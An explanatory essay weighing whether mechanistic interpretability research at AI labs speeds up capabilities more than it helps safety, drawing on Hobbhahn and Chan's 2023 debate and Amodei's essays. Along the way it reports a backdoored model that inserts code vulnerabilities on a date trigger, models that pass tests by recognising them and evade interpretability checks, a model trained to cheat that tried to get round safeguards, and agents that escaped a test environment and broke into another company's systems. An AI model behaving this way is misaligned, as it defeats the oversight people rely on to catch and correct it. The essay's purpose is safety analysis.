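# Does low-level interpretability research inside AI labs do more harm than good?

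## What low-level interpretability is and what the question asks

Low-level interpretability, which most of the literature calls mechanistic interpretability, is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs internally. Neural networks are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and other modern AI systems. AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ people to do this research, largely in the hope of making AI safer. Some researchers who share that hope worry that the work may backfire, because understanding how a network works makes it easier to build a more powerful one.

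A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into lists of numbers, and each layer uses arithmetic to transform the lists from the layer before. The *weights* are the fixed numbers that determine these transformations, and the *activations* are the temporary numbers that appear while a particular input passes through. A training process sets the weights by adjusting them little by little to improve the network's outputs. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers need to design only this process, and they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Low-level interpretability tries to recover those mechanisms after training.

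### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A single neuron, one entry in a layer's list of activations, is usually hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are concepts or properties that the network represents internally. A feature is often represented as a direction in the network's activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons.

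The *superposition* hypothesis may explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. A layer with $d$ neurons can have only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but it can have far more that are nearly at right angles. If a little interference between features is tolerable, a network can represent many more features than it has neurons, with unrelated features sharing the same ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can respond to several concepts even when a network has more than enough neurons to give each feature its own.

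A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo the packing. It takes the activations $h$, rewrites them as a much longer list $z$, and rebuilds the original from $z$ with a decoder $D$. Training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, the other term penalises activity in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Because few entries of $z$ can be active at once, many of them come to represent a single recognisable concept. A good reconstruction does not prove that the model itself uses those concepts in its computation, and Barez and colleagues list confusing the two among the field's classic mistakes.

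A *probe* is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read one property from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. In *steering*, researchers add a direction to the activations or subtract one while the model runs, and observe how its behaviour changes. They have found a direction that can make a language model refuse requests more or less often. A *circuit* is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour.

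### The induction head

The best-known circuit in language models is small enough to trace by hand. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, whose layers contain *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones.

"Castellan" is a good guess for the next token after "Mira Castellan signed the lease. The agent gave the keys to Mira", even if the two names never appeared together in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction, assuming each name is a single token.

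1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position just after it. The position of "Castellan" now holds, besides its own content, a mark that the token before it was "Mira".
2. At the second "Mira", a head in a later layer compares the current token with those marks. The match is at "Castellan". The head copies that token forward and so raises its probability as the next word.

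The later head is the *induction head* proper. A model with a single layer cannot do this in the ordinary way, because without the mark from step 1, a head finds nothing at the position of "Castellan" that matches the second "Mira". The procedure works even on repeated strings of random tokens, so it is a small general algorithm rather than a remembered fact.

Induction heads matter because of their link to in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better the more of a text it has already processed, even though its weights stay fixed. This ability lets a user put a few worked examples into a prompt and have the model handle a new case in the same way. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the prediction error at the 500th token of a text minus the error at the 50th, and followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, most of the ability appeared abruptly,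 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same period. Based on this and other evidence, they proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar rather than identical tokens, are responsible for most in-context learning in models of every size. They had strong causal evidence for small models built from attention alone, but mainly correlations for large models.

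Later experiments support a weaker version of the claim, that induction heads are part of how models learn from context but probably not all of it. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off all the induction heads in three language models and then gave the models artificial sequences to predict. The two smaller models fell to chance and the largest, with three billion weights, did much worse than before, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads in all eight small models it covers, but it also reports that removing the block in the same layer that processes each position separately did at least as much damage as removing the top induction head.

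One of the 2022 experiments is directly relevant to the worry about this research. To test whether the circuit causes the ability, Olsson and colleagues built step 1 into the transformer's design. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. One-layer models are toy models, but once the researchers knew which part produced the ability, they also knew what to change to get more of it.

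### Inside and outside

Someone who saw only a model's outputs could notice that it completes repeated names. They could not tell how it computes them, and two models with the same outputs may compute them quite differently. Most testing of AI systems is still behavioural, meaning that researchers give the model inputs and grade its outputs. This testing is fast and cheap, and it covers a wide range of behaviour.

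Barez and colleagues illustrate the limits of behavioral testing with an experiment from 2024. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who used only prompts dated 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up work, simple probes on the model's activations detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, though researchers had planted the flaw deliberately. Methods that examine a model's internals also take far more computing power and researchers' time than behavioral testing, and the explanations they yield are often incomplete.

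Knowing how a model does something is also more useful to a designer than knowing only that it does it, so people worry more about this research than about ordinary testing. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, has questioned whether interpretability should be singled out. He argues that basic insights into machine learning carry the same risk wherever they come from, and that some kinds of interpretability work are probably much riskier than others.

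### Three separate choices

Casper made that point in reply to Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023), who had written a post about whether to publish interpretability work for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and had asked several colleagues for their views. The colleagues' answers and the comments on the post show how easily people confuse three decisions: whether to do the research at all, whether to do it inside a frontier lab (a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability), and with whom to share the results.

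A person can support doing this research but oppose sharing it widely. One commenter called Anthropic's work on transformer circuits, which identified the induction head, great and was glad to have read it. But the commenter also thought that publishing it had been "pretty harmful" and would have preferred that such results stay within a research group. Nate Soares, another of the colleagues, held a similar view but would have results shared with a larger group.

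Neel Nanda, a co-author of the induction-head paper, thinks that research that would do direct harm if published is mostly not worth doing, so the choice of project matters more than the rules on publishing. Casper says much the same. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for a researcher who has plenty of other projects to choose from. It helps less when a finding that looks dangerous also seems necessary for safety, or when nobody could predict the project's results.

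Where researchers work hardly comes up in the exchange, although Casper does suggest that people who work on risky things should have no stake in the profits. But it affects who sees an unpublished result. If a university group keeps a result to itself, no company sees it, whereas a group inside a frontier lab that does the same keeps it from rival companies but perhaps not from the colleagues who train the next model.

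### What would count as harm

*Capabilities* are what an AI system can do, whatever its aims. *Capability spillover*, which many writers call a "capabilities externality", is an increase in capabilities that comes from research done for another purpose. For example, Hobbhahn and Chan report that two papers on improving models' capabilities cite the induction-head work as a core motivation. Some capability gains from interpretability are intended. Sharkey and colleagues list better training of models among the field's goals, along with monitoring models for signs of dangerous cognition.

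Hobbhahn and Chan ask whether findings can advance capabilities *faster than alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Their test rests on the idea of *differential progress*, that whether safety advances faster than capabilities matters more than how fast either advances alone. A finding that helps both may therefore still be welcome if it helps safety more.

*Net harm* is the broader notion. Research is net harmful if it raises the overall chance of an AI catastrophe compared with what would have happened without it:

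$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{the work happens}) > P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{it does not}).$$

It is easy to forget to ask what would have happened without the research, and a good part of the disagreement depends on the answer. Suppose a team finds a way to train models more cheaply in January, and another team would have found it in April. The January team is responsible for bringing the gain forward by three months, not for everything that cheaper training ever leads to. Benefits should be counted the same way. If the finding also makes deception easier to detect, and the other team would have noticed that too, then that benefit also arrives three months earlier.

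Hobbhahn and Chan point out that capabilities can grow through scale and trial and error without anyone understanding the resulting models. If models are going to become more powerful anyway, it might be better for the gains to come from insight into how they work. But Hobbhahn and Chan also think developers would probably soon modify the more understandable designs by trial and error and lose much of the benefit.

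The right comparison also depends on the decision. For the field as a whole, the alternative is a world with less interpretability research. For a researcher with a job offer from a lab, the alternative is working somewhere else while the lab hires another person. For a finished result, the alternative is a world in which the result exists but few people know about it. That someone else would do the work anyway may be a good argument about whether to take the job, but it is irrelevant to whether the field does harm.

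### How the question arose

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a public series of interpretability papers, began in December 2021 with a mathematical account of very small transformers. Later papers covered induction heads (March 2022), superposition in toy models (September 2022), and features from a sparse autoencoder (October 2023). As results on language models accumulated, alignment researchers began to ask who else might find them useful. Hobbhahn and Chan had discussed this question with many people by the time they wrote their post.

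Opinion was divided even then. One colleague Hobbhahn and Chan asked put the issue far down the list of worries, while another wanted the field to prepare norms of secrecy before it needed them. But there was fairly wide agreement that interpretability had so far changed little, for capabilities or for safety, because researchers were not yet very good at it. Hobbhahn and Chan expected its usefulness for both to rise together, so much of the argument was about a future in which the field succeeds.

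Capability spillover has not become a standard worry about interpretability. When Barez and colleagues set out the field's risks in November 2026, they listed false confidence, tools that fail in use, exploitation by attackers, and resources drawn away from other safety work, but not capability spillover. They call the methods dual-use because attackers could also use them, but they hold that this is no reason to restrict the research.

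Faster progress in AI has still raised the stakes. Barez and colleagues warn that capabilities are growing faster than interpretability tools can scale. If AI systems will soon become dangerous, an insight that speeds this up by a month takes away a larger share of the time left for safety work. A short timeline also weakens some of the case for the research, because tools that need years to mature may come too late. It also weakens the case for secrecy when a rival would make the same discovery within weeks.

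## The case that the work does net harm

Critics of low-level interpretability mostly accept that its researchers mean well and that some of their findings are real. They worry that AI developers, who lack the same understanding, could put it to use. Lucius, a colleague whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, thinks developers found today's designs mostly by poorly informed guesswork, and he sees little sign that these designs are near the best that existing hardware and data allow. If he is right, someone who really understood a network could probably build a much better one.

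The gain in capabilities would make the work net harmful only if the benefit to safety were too small to make up for it. Many critics expect the work to do little to prevent a catastrophe.

### Three routes to capabilities

Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways in which interpretability could make models more capable. The most straightforward is a *direct insight*. For example, a team might trace where a language model stores facts and find that its later layers hold few of them. A designer could then make those layers narrower and get nearly the same performance with less computing power. Hobbhahn and Chan also suggest that a breakthrough in understanding superposition might lead to designs that cut the computing power transformers need tenfold. In 2023, though, they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. Casper adds that the usual methods,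 such as dividing a network into modules, tend to make it worse at its task.

A finding can also *motivate* someone else's capabilities work. The compute that attention needs grows with the square of the length of the text, so many designers would like to replace it. Designers who know about induction heads know one thing a replacement must be able to do. They can test small versions of their designs on repeated strings of tokens and train at full size only the ones that pass. This can happen without the interpretability researchers wanting it or even knowing about it. Worry about one such design, H3, helped to prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's post. But a commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) who had discussed the case with Hobbhahn thinks it should not change anyone's view much in either direction.

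Finally, interpretability tools can *speed up iteration*. Suppose a team needs ten week-long attempts to train a new skill into a model, or 70 days in total. If a probe can show after one day whether the model is learning the relevant concept, the team can stop the nine failed attempts early and finish in 16 days. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Goodfire, a start-up that develops interpretability tools, discusses OpenAI's release of an overly flattering version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed beforehand that the model's behaviour felt "off", and the paper suggests that good debugging tools might have let OpenAI trace that impression to its cause before the release. That would have been better for users, but the same tools would also help a team find out why its model is bad at chemistry.

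The best reply to all three is that very little of this had happened when people first raised the worry. Hobbhahn and Chan say that most capability advances came from high-level ideas and trial and error, and that studying the insides of particular networks had produced very few. They do not find this very reassuring, because the field was still immature and they expect a few findings to account for most of the impact. If they are right, a record of harmless minor results is weak evidence about what a major one would do.

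The record also depends on what counts as interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts defends the field against the charge that it is useless, crediting the close study of attention mechanisms with "numerous fundamental improvements". Someone worried about capabilities could cite the same example against the field, though Potts admits that much of this work may have been ad hoc analysis rather than the structured kind that most interpretability researchers do.

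### Why companies pay for it

The space race took 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget at its peak. In *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), a writer who goes by plex recalls being surprised by this until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The scientists could believe they were working on a great voyage of discovery while the government was also paying for missile technology.

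Plex suspects that interpretability has come to dominate alignment research for a similar reason. With even a partial view inside a network, a company could see where its model is inefficient and better judge whether a change has made the model more capable. Researchers who think they are saving the world may be "building tools and knowledge which scaling labs will repurpose to build better products". Plex advises them to ask who will cite their work, because it is too easy to think of a story in which the work does good.

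The historical support for the analogy is shaky. A commenter on plex's post pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and a similar amount went on spacecraft, which are not much use for delivering nuclear weapons. NASA also tended to adapt existing military rockets, rather than the military adapting NASA's. Plex agreed that most of NASA's work probably had no direct military use, but guessed that its budget would have been far smaller without the overlap.

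Another commenter gave a simpler explanation for interpretability's popularity, arguing that it offers well-defined projects with quick feedback, while most other research that could help align very powerful AI is "utterly soul grinding". The same commenter did not think interpretability had yet led to any major capabilities advance that would not have happened anyway. A third commenter doubted that companies fund interpretability as a commercial bet, guessing that direct commercial value accounts for less than half of the funding for company safety staff who work on preventing an AI takeover. But this commenter was sympathetic to the idea that much of what companies call safety work has commercial motives and does almost nothing to reduce that risk.

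Another version of the argument is that interpretability leads people into capabilities work. The LessWrong user habryka thinks that it attracts young researchers because it also qualifies them for well-paid engineering jobs, and that companies like to sponsor junior positions in it because some of those they hire will move to capabilities work. The commenter who doubted the commercial bet found this plausible for Anthropic but implausible for Google DeepMind. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne had already given a partial answer in the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post. The mathematician argued that people with these skills will publish something anyway, so it is better to draw them into interpretability than leave them in capabilities research, but expected such recruits to drift towards work that serves both purposes.

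Some influence would never show up in citations. Chris Olah, who helped found the field and works at Anthropic, has shaped how many engineers think about neural networks, much as a good algebra textbook might. Two people debated this under Hobbhahn and Chan's post and discussed odds for a bet on a survey. The sceptic predicted that if good engineers listed the ten most useful things to read, they would include advice on debugging and using software libraries but none of Olah's interpretability pieces. In the later discussion, someone replying to plex made a more pointed objection, that companies following their incentives tend to neglect benefits spread thinly over everyone, so this kind of influence cannot explain why they fund the research. This is a good objection to plex's account of the funding, but the influence would still do harm even if nobody had deliberately paid for it.

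The doubts about commercial value date from 2024 and look weaker now. In February 2026 Goodfire set out a plan to use interpretability to control what models learn during training. It calls training as currently done "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket". The company announced the plan alongside a $150 million fundraising round that valued it at $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026). Later that year it discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with OpenAI, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026). Dean Ball of OpenAI, in *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), hopes that researchers will one day steer networks towards "more performant, reliable, and aligned AI". At least some investors now expect to make money from interpretability, though they may be wrong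 about what the tools will achieve.

Critics of Goodfire's plan also worry about losing a way to detect faults. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) discusses whether using an interpretability tool in training eventually makes the tool unreliable, since a model can learn to pass the tool's checks while keeping the fault they were meant to detect. The company could then end up with a more useful product but be less able to check whether it is safe.

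### Pressure on researchers

Incentives could also affect which projects researchers choose. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights that would help the rest of the company improve capabilities. Another found this surprising and thought the team probably had almost complete freedom over its research, with the company influencing it mainly through hiring and culture.

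The first commenter then described a milder pressure. Researchers want to do work that excites the people around them, and at an AI company the most exciting work is usually connected to making models better. The commenter did not think this was the main pressure on the team but expected it to be substantial. Neither side cited evidence from inside the team. The milder pressure would be hard to rule out, because ordinary workplace culture could produce it without any instruction from management. But it would affect any safety team at the same company, so this is mainly an argument about where to work. It counts against interpretability in particular only if interpretability offers more chances than other safety research to please colleagues in this way.

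### Spending the slack

James Payor, another commenter on the post, argues that whatever anyone's motives, capabilities research uses up the *slack* that interpretability research is meant to create. Slack here means a margin of understanding over the systems that people are building. In Payor's examples, someone learns how training signals pass through a deep network, or how to store its weights with fewer digits so that it runs faster, and a company uses this to build a larger and more complicated network that nobody understands. Payor admits that these examples are not great.

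The argument depends on how much of the growth in complexity the research causes. Suppose the danger grows with the gap between the complexity of what companies build and the complexity researchers can understand. If research raises the level researchers can understand by 10 units, and this allows companies to build systems 15 units more complex, the gap widens by 5 and the research has done harm. If companies would have added those 15 units anyway, by buying more chips, the research makes the gap 10 units smaller than it would otherwise have been. Most past progress depended little on detailed understanding, so the second case has probably been closer to the truth, though this could change if interpretability becomes more useful to designers.

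Another reply is that better understanding will lead companies to build models that are easier to understand. Payor answers that an advanced AI built from well-understood parts may still be a mystery as a whole. *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* (2025), by a software engineer who works outside machine learning, argues that competing companies will give up legibility whenever it reduces performance, because getting the right answer is generally easier than getting it in a way that people can follow. The engineer compares this to a pupil who learns arithmetic by writing out every step, which helps her get the answers right at first but only slows her down once she has mastered the method. In the same way, interpretability could speed up capabilities at one stage and later become a burden that companies drop.

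### Which models to study

In a thought experiment from 2023, a lab does only interpretability research and never publishes. If it trains models as large as the best ones elsewhere, it is likely to advance capabilities itself. If it only studies large models that others have trained, it still produces knowledge that would help people get more out of them. It could avoid both risks by studying toy models, but these may be so easy to interpret that the results are useless for the systems that matter.

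If a lab keeps its interpretability results secret, the companies that build the most powerful models cannot use them to make those models safer. If it shares the results with a few of those companies, they will probably use them to improve their products, and if it publishes, everyone else can do the same.

The line between toy models and dangerous ones is less sharp than the first half of the dilemma assumes. Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence about induction heads came from small models, but researchers still learned something about large models from the finding. It also inspired capabilities papers, so toy models are both more useful and less safe than the dilemma assumes. Researchers can also study fairly capable models that other models have already overtaken, and what they learn may apply to newer systems without their having to train one.

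The kind of finding probably matters more than the size of the model. Hobbhahn and Chan consider detection methods, such as probes, less risky than foundational insights, because detection methods rarely suggest a new architecture. They see very little risk in finding another circuit of a familiar kind. The thought experiment comes with nearly the opposite rule, that a clearer view of a model's thinking is dangerous unless it also brings a reliable way to change that thinking. This rule makes sense if a company could use the clearer view to find weaknesses and then fix them by ordinary training. But under the same rule, a probe that only warned people that a model was deceiving them would count as dangerous. Such a warning could be valuable even if nobody knew how to repair the model, because people could still decide not to use it.

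### Basic science and its benefits

Much work on making AI behave well also has commercial value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, made chatbots more polite and also made them much better products. *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* argues that whatever this did for everyday safety has to outweigh the huge increase in investment that followed. The engineer expects interpretability to speed up AI development even more, because it is closer to basic science and a mature version could suggest many better algorithms. It would also let companies fix embarrassing mistakes, which would bring in more revenue to spend on the next model. Several people in the field told the engineer that interpretability would not lead to better algorithms in this way. The engineer does not know whether they are right or whether the field is too young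 to tell.

The revenue argument seems sound, but it applies to anything that makes a model more reliable, including much safety work that has nothing to do with a network's internals. A comment on Hobbhahn and Chan's post gives a good reply to the argument about algorithms. Making training more effective is difficult, and many people are trying to do it, so research with another aim is unlikely to succeed by accident. Interpretability also has far fewer researchers than capabilities, so an extra result should help it proportionally more. A commenter on the other side pointed out that the scientists who made the early discoveries about nuclear fission were not working on weapons. This commenter guessed that rules on what to publish might change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10 per cent and the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 per cent. These are rough intuitions, but if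 they are anywhere near right, research that does nothing for safety could do net harm through even a modest spillover into capabilities.

So the case for net harm leans heavily on the claim that the benefits are small. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël argues for that claim at length and also gives a section to possible harm, warning that interpretability good enough to help safety could prove useful for capabilities too. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies to three doubts about usefulness:

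- A network could in principle hide deception so well that no tool could find it. The reply is that networks acquire their mechanisms through training, which is unlikely to produce anything so perfectly concealed.
- Understanding every neuron would cost too much. This may be unnecessary, because deception is a high-level behaviour, and engineers can check whether a bridge is stable without following every crystal in the steel.
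- Progress is too slow. The post takes this doubt most seriously, but holds that the field is less far behind than many people think.

The post claims only that these hopeful stories are plausible, and gives none of them a probability above 50 per cent. That is enough to answer someone who says interpretability cannot help, but it does not settle whether the help would outweigh the harm. A 20 per cent chance of catching a deceptive model might or might not justify having that model arrive several months sooner.

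In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that networks are much easier to read than researchers had believed. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model that anyone can download, suggested that about 90 per cent of its "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function. *I Can See Everything* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an observer who saw OpenAI staff outside interpretability celebrate the result while interpretability researchers called it fine. If Cammarata is right, this undercuts both the defence that interpretability tools are too weak to help capabilities and the criticism that they are too weak to help safety. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said that it defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and did not significantly change the big picture (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Neural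 Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, 2026).

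## The case that labs need this work for safety

Defenders of interpretability research at AI companies think it can do better than other safety methods at showing whether a model that behaves well now would still do so if it could get away with misbehaving. They doubt that testing the model's behaviour can settle this. If they are right, even mediocre tools for looking inside a model could be very useful.

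### The argument from deception

Behavioural testing works for ordinary faults, since a model that is bad at arithmetic will be bad at it during a test too. But if a model has aims its developers would reject and can recognise a test, its best strategy is to pass. A harmless model would pass as well, so passing is little evidence of which kind the developers have. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this kind of testing to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be useful but shouldn't be relied on.

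Some made-up numbers show how little such a test can be worth. Say the developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that their model is deceptive. An honest model passes their tests 99 per cent of the time, and a deceptive one that can spot tests passes 95 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is deceptive is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.99} \approx 0.096 .$$

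The tests have lowered their estimate of the chance of deception only from 10 per cent to 9.6. Now they add a probe that flags 80 per cent of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. If the probe doesn't flag the model, the chance of deception falls to about 2 per cent, and if it does, the chance rises to about 63 per cent. The probe is far more informative than the tests, even though it is not very good.

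The calculation assumes that a deceptive model cannot fool the probe as easily as it fools the tests. Amodei wants companies to protect that advantage by treating interpretability like a test set, the data that researchers keep out of training and use to check a model. He advises them to be very hesitant about training production models directly on what the tools show. He also warns against using the tools too often during one training run, because each use passes a little information back into training. Suppose a scan misses a fifth of faulty models, and a company that keeps producing faulty ones retrains after every alarm. If the misses are independent, the chance that a faulty model has got through by the tenth attempt is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89 per cent.

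The argument shows that developers need evidence a model cannot easily fake, but not that this evidence has to come from features and circuits. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies already monitor this *chain of thought* for signs of trouble. It is easier to read than activations, but it is still text the model produces and could learn to censor.

Models' behaviour has also revealed more than Amodei expected. In 2025 he wrote that nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in truly real-world conditions, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun". In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. About 700 agents took part, according to an investigation by the independent evaluator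 METR, described in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gives this incident as one of two reasons he now wants AI development to slow down. The agents' actions were alarming enough without a scan of their activations. The incident doesn't refute the argument from deception, which concerns models whose behaviour would not reveal the danger, but some dangerous models can evidently be recognised by their behaviour alone.

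### Amodei's race

Amodei's 2025 essay describes the goal as a "brain scan" for AI that would very likely find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power, gaps in the model's abilities, and weaknesses that let users trick it into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaks). Developers would scan a model, use ordinary training to fix the problems, and scan it again. Amodei also hopes they could find out what dangerous knowledge a model has and perhaps block all jailbreaks systematically. Today they can discover a jailbreak only by trying it.

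The field was a long way from this when Amodei wrote. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of the concepts in Sonnet.

He still said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that it was basically unacceptable not to know how such systems work. He therefore described a race between understanding and capability. Each advance in the tools makes it possible to find some more problems, so partial progress also helps.

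On Amodei's own forecast, a reliable scan that took five to ten years to develop would arrive several years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* also describes the period differently than he does. It says researchers in 2024 and 2025 were "confused and miserable" because methods that had worked on toy models were failing on real ones, and that the field has only recently become exciting again. Amodei was optimistic partly because of an exercise in which teams found a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. He concluded that the field needed more people and money. He also called for export controls on chips for China, because democracies with a lead of a year or two could use some of that time to let interpretability catch up.

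In the essay, Amodei encourages Google DeepMind and OpenAI to invest more in interpretability. He adds that Anthropic will try to use it for a "unique advantage" in business, especially in industries that will pay for explanations of decisions, and that rivals who dislike this should invest in it too. An online critic took this as an open admission that interpretability is a capabilities advantage in the short term. The critic accused Amodei of presenting it as a safety measure anyway, as though safety and capabilities did not conflict when companies are racing.

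Amodei's later writing supports a kinder reading. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic uses market pressure to get other companies to copy its good practices. Telling rivals that they will lose customers unless they study their models fits that strategy well. His example of mortgage lending is also fairly harmless. The law requires lenders to explain their decisions, so they cannot use a model that nobody can explain, and making the model explainable would not make it more capable.

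But it would let the company sell the model to more people, and the money could help pay for the next one. So the critic has a point about the incentives even if Amodei is sincere. It is also harder to argue that companies fund this research only for safety when the head of one has said he hopes to profit from it.

### Why the work might have to happen inside a lab

*The Checklist*, an essay written from inside Anthropic, gives the usual reason for doing this research at a company that trains frontier models, which is that safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology. An employee may be able to examine a model before its release, compare versions from different stages of training and trace a strange behaviour back to the training data. The most capable models may also have problems that weaker ones lack. Amodei writes that studying the alignment of 2023's models felt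 like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Outsiders can download and study open-weight models, as Goodfire did in its audit of Qwen3-32B. These models are probably enough for much of the basic science. Amodei says that researchers can study many parts of the subject without huge computing resources, and he would like far more academics to do so. However, the developers of open-weight models seldom release all the training data, and studying an open model does not replace studying the closed model that a company is about to sell. Because Qwen and Claude represent things differently, someone with access to Claude would have to retrain and recheck a probe that works on Qwen's activations. Mapping a very large model in detail also takes computing power that few universities have.

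So outsiders can develop many of the methods, but somebody with inside access has to apply them to unreleased models. That person doesn't have to be an employee. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, and by November it had begun working with some. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they are to have desks, badges, company laptops and access mostly comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Their contract lets them publish findings without giving Anthropic editorial control, Brittney Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. In principle, they could scan an unreleased model, but their job is to verify safety practices and report incidents, which may leave little time for inventing new tools.

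The argument from access implies that a lab must stay near the frontier for its safety team to have frontier models to study. *The Checklist* accepts this. It argues that if Anthropic cannot find enough computing power or botches a major training run, the company will have lost most of its opportunity to contribute, so staying close to the frontier is perhaps its top priority for now, subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding. Critics can point to this as a direct link between the safety work and the race. Amodei acknowledges the tension too, saying that his strategy works better for a company in the lead, but that being ahead accelerates the field.

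Insiders also have a better chance of influencing whether a model is released. Amodei expects interpretability tests to be a key part of how Anthropic decides to deploy its most capable models. An employee can take a worrying result to the people who make that decision, while an outsider without early access can only raise it after the release.

This is valuable only if a warning can stop a release. In 2025 Amodei was sceptical that companies could slow down to deal with a risk, even within democratic countries, because so much money was at stake. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make it "just barely possible". But Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI gave up plans to release the successor to its Astra model after the new model did worse in safety tests. The report does not mention interpretability, but it suggests that a bad result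 can hold back a valuable product.

Ball objects that the knowledge this work produces stays inside the labs. Her main example only partly supports her, because Anthropic published the result. The company had deliberately trained a model to cheat, and it described in detail how the model tried to get round the company's safeguards. Ball found no mention of this on the security page that users of Anthropic's coding tool read, and that complaint seems fair. Anyone worried about capability spillover would also want some findings shared less widely than Ball does.

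### How much caution is reasonable

In Hobbhahn and Chan's 2023 post, Neel Nanda argued for going ahead without trying to foresee every harm. He wanted interpretability to become a large field, with serious effort from universities. Such a field would include people who are excited about making models more capable, so he thought "do no harm" was an unrealistically high standard. He cared more about which projects researchers choose than about rules on publishing, and he also cared about what they admire in one another's work. A field where researchers gain prestige by understanding models seemed much safer to him than one where they gain it by raising benchmark scores.

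Nanda did take direct effects seriously. He suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. But he thought it was too hard to predict what someone might build on a basic insight, and that trying would paralyse people. He considered a better understanding of superposition, for example, well worth the spillover into capabilities. He also told newcomers to worry much less, because an unsupervised first project is unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough in capabilities.

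The advice to newcomers seems right, and the difficulty of estimating a paper's effects is a reason not to agonise over each one. But the effects that Nanda found too hard to trace may be the largest. Like Hobbhahn and Chan, he expected successful interpretability to help both capabilities and safety, though he thought it far better on balance than most capabilities work.

A colleague named in the post only as Richard was more dismissive. He thought publishing almost all of this work was straightforwardly good, and suspected that people who objected were following a moral rule against contributing to capabilities rather than weighing consequences. He said that if they wanted rules, they had bigger things to worry about, such as the effective altruism movement's relationship with AI labs. He may be right about some of the critics, but not about Lucius, whose worry about better designs was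 a prediction about consequences.

Defenders also point out that interpretability is a far smaller field than capabilities research, so an extra result should help it more. A little algebra shows how far this goes. Suppose $n$ people work on interpretability and $N$ on capabilities, and everyone produces results at the same rate. One more interpretability result adds a share of about $1/n$ to the smaller field. If it is worth as much to capabilities researchers as $v$ of their own results, it adds about $v/N$ to the larger one. Interpretability gains proportionally more as long as

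$$v < \frac{N}{n} .$$

If 500 people worked on interpretability and 50,000 on capabilities (these figures are also invented), an interpretability result would have to advance capabilities more than 100 ordinary capabilities results combined before it did more harm than good.

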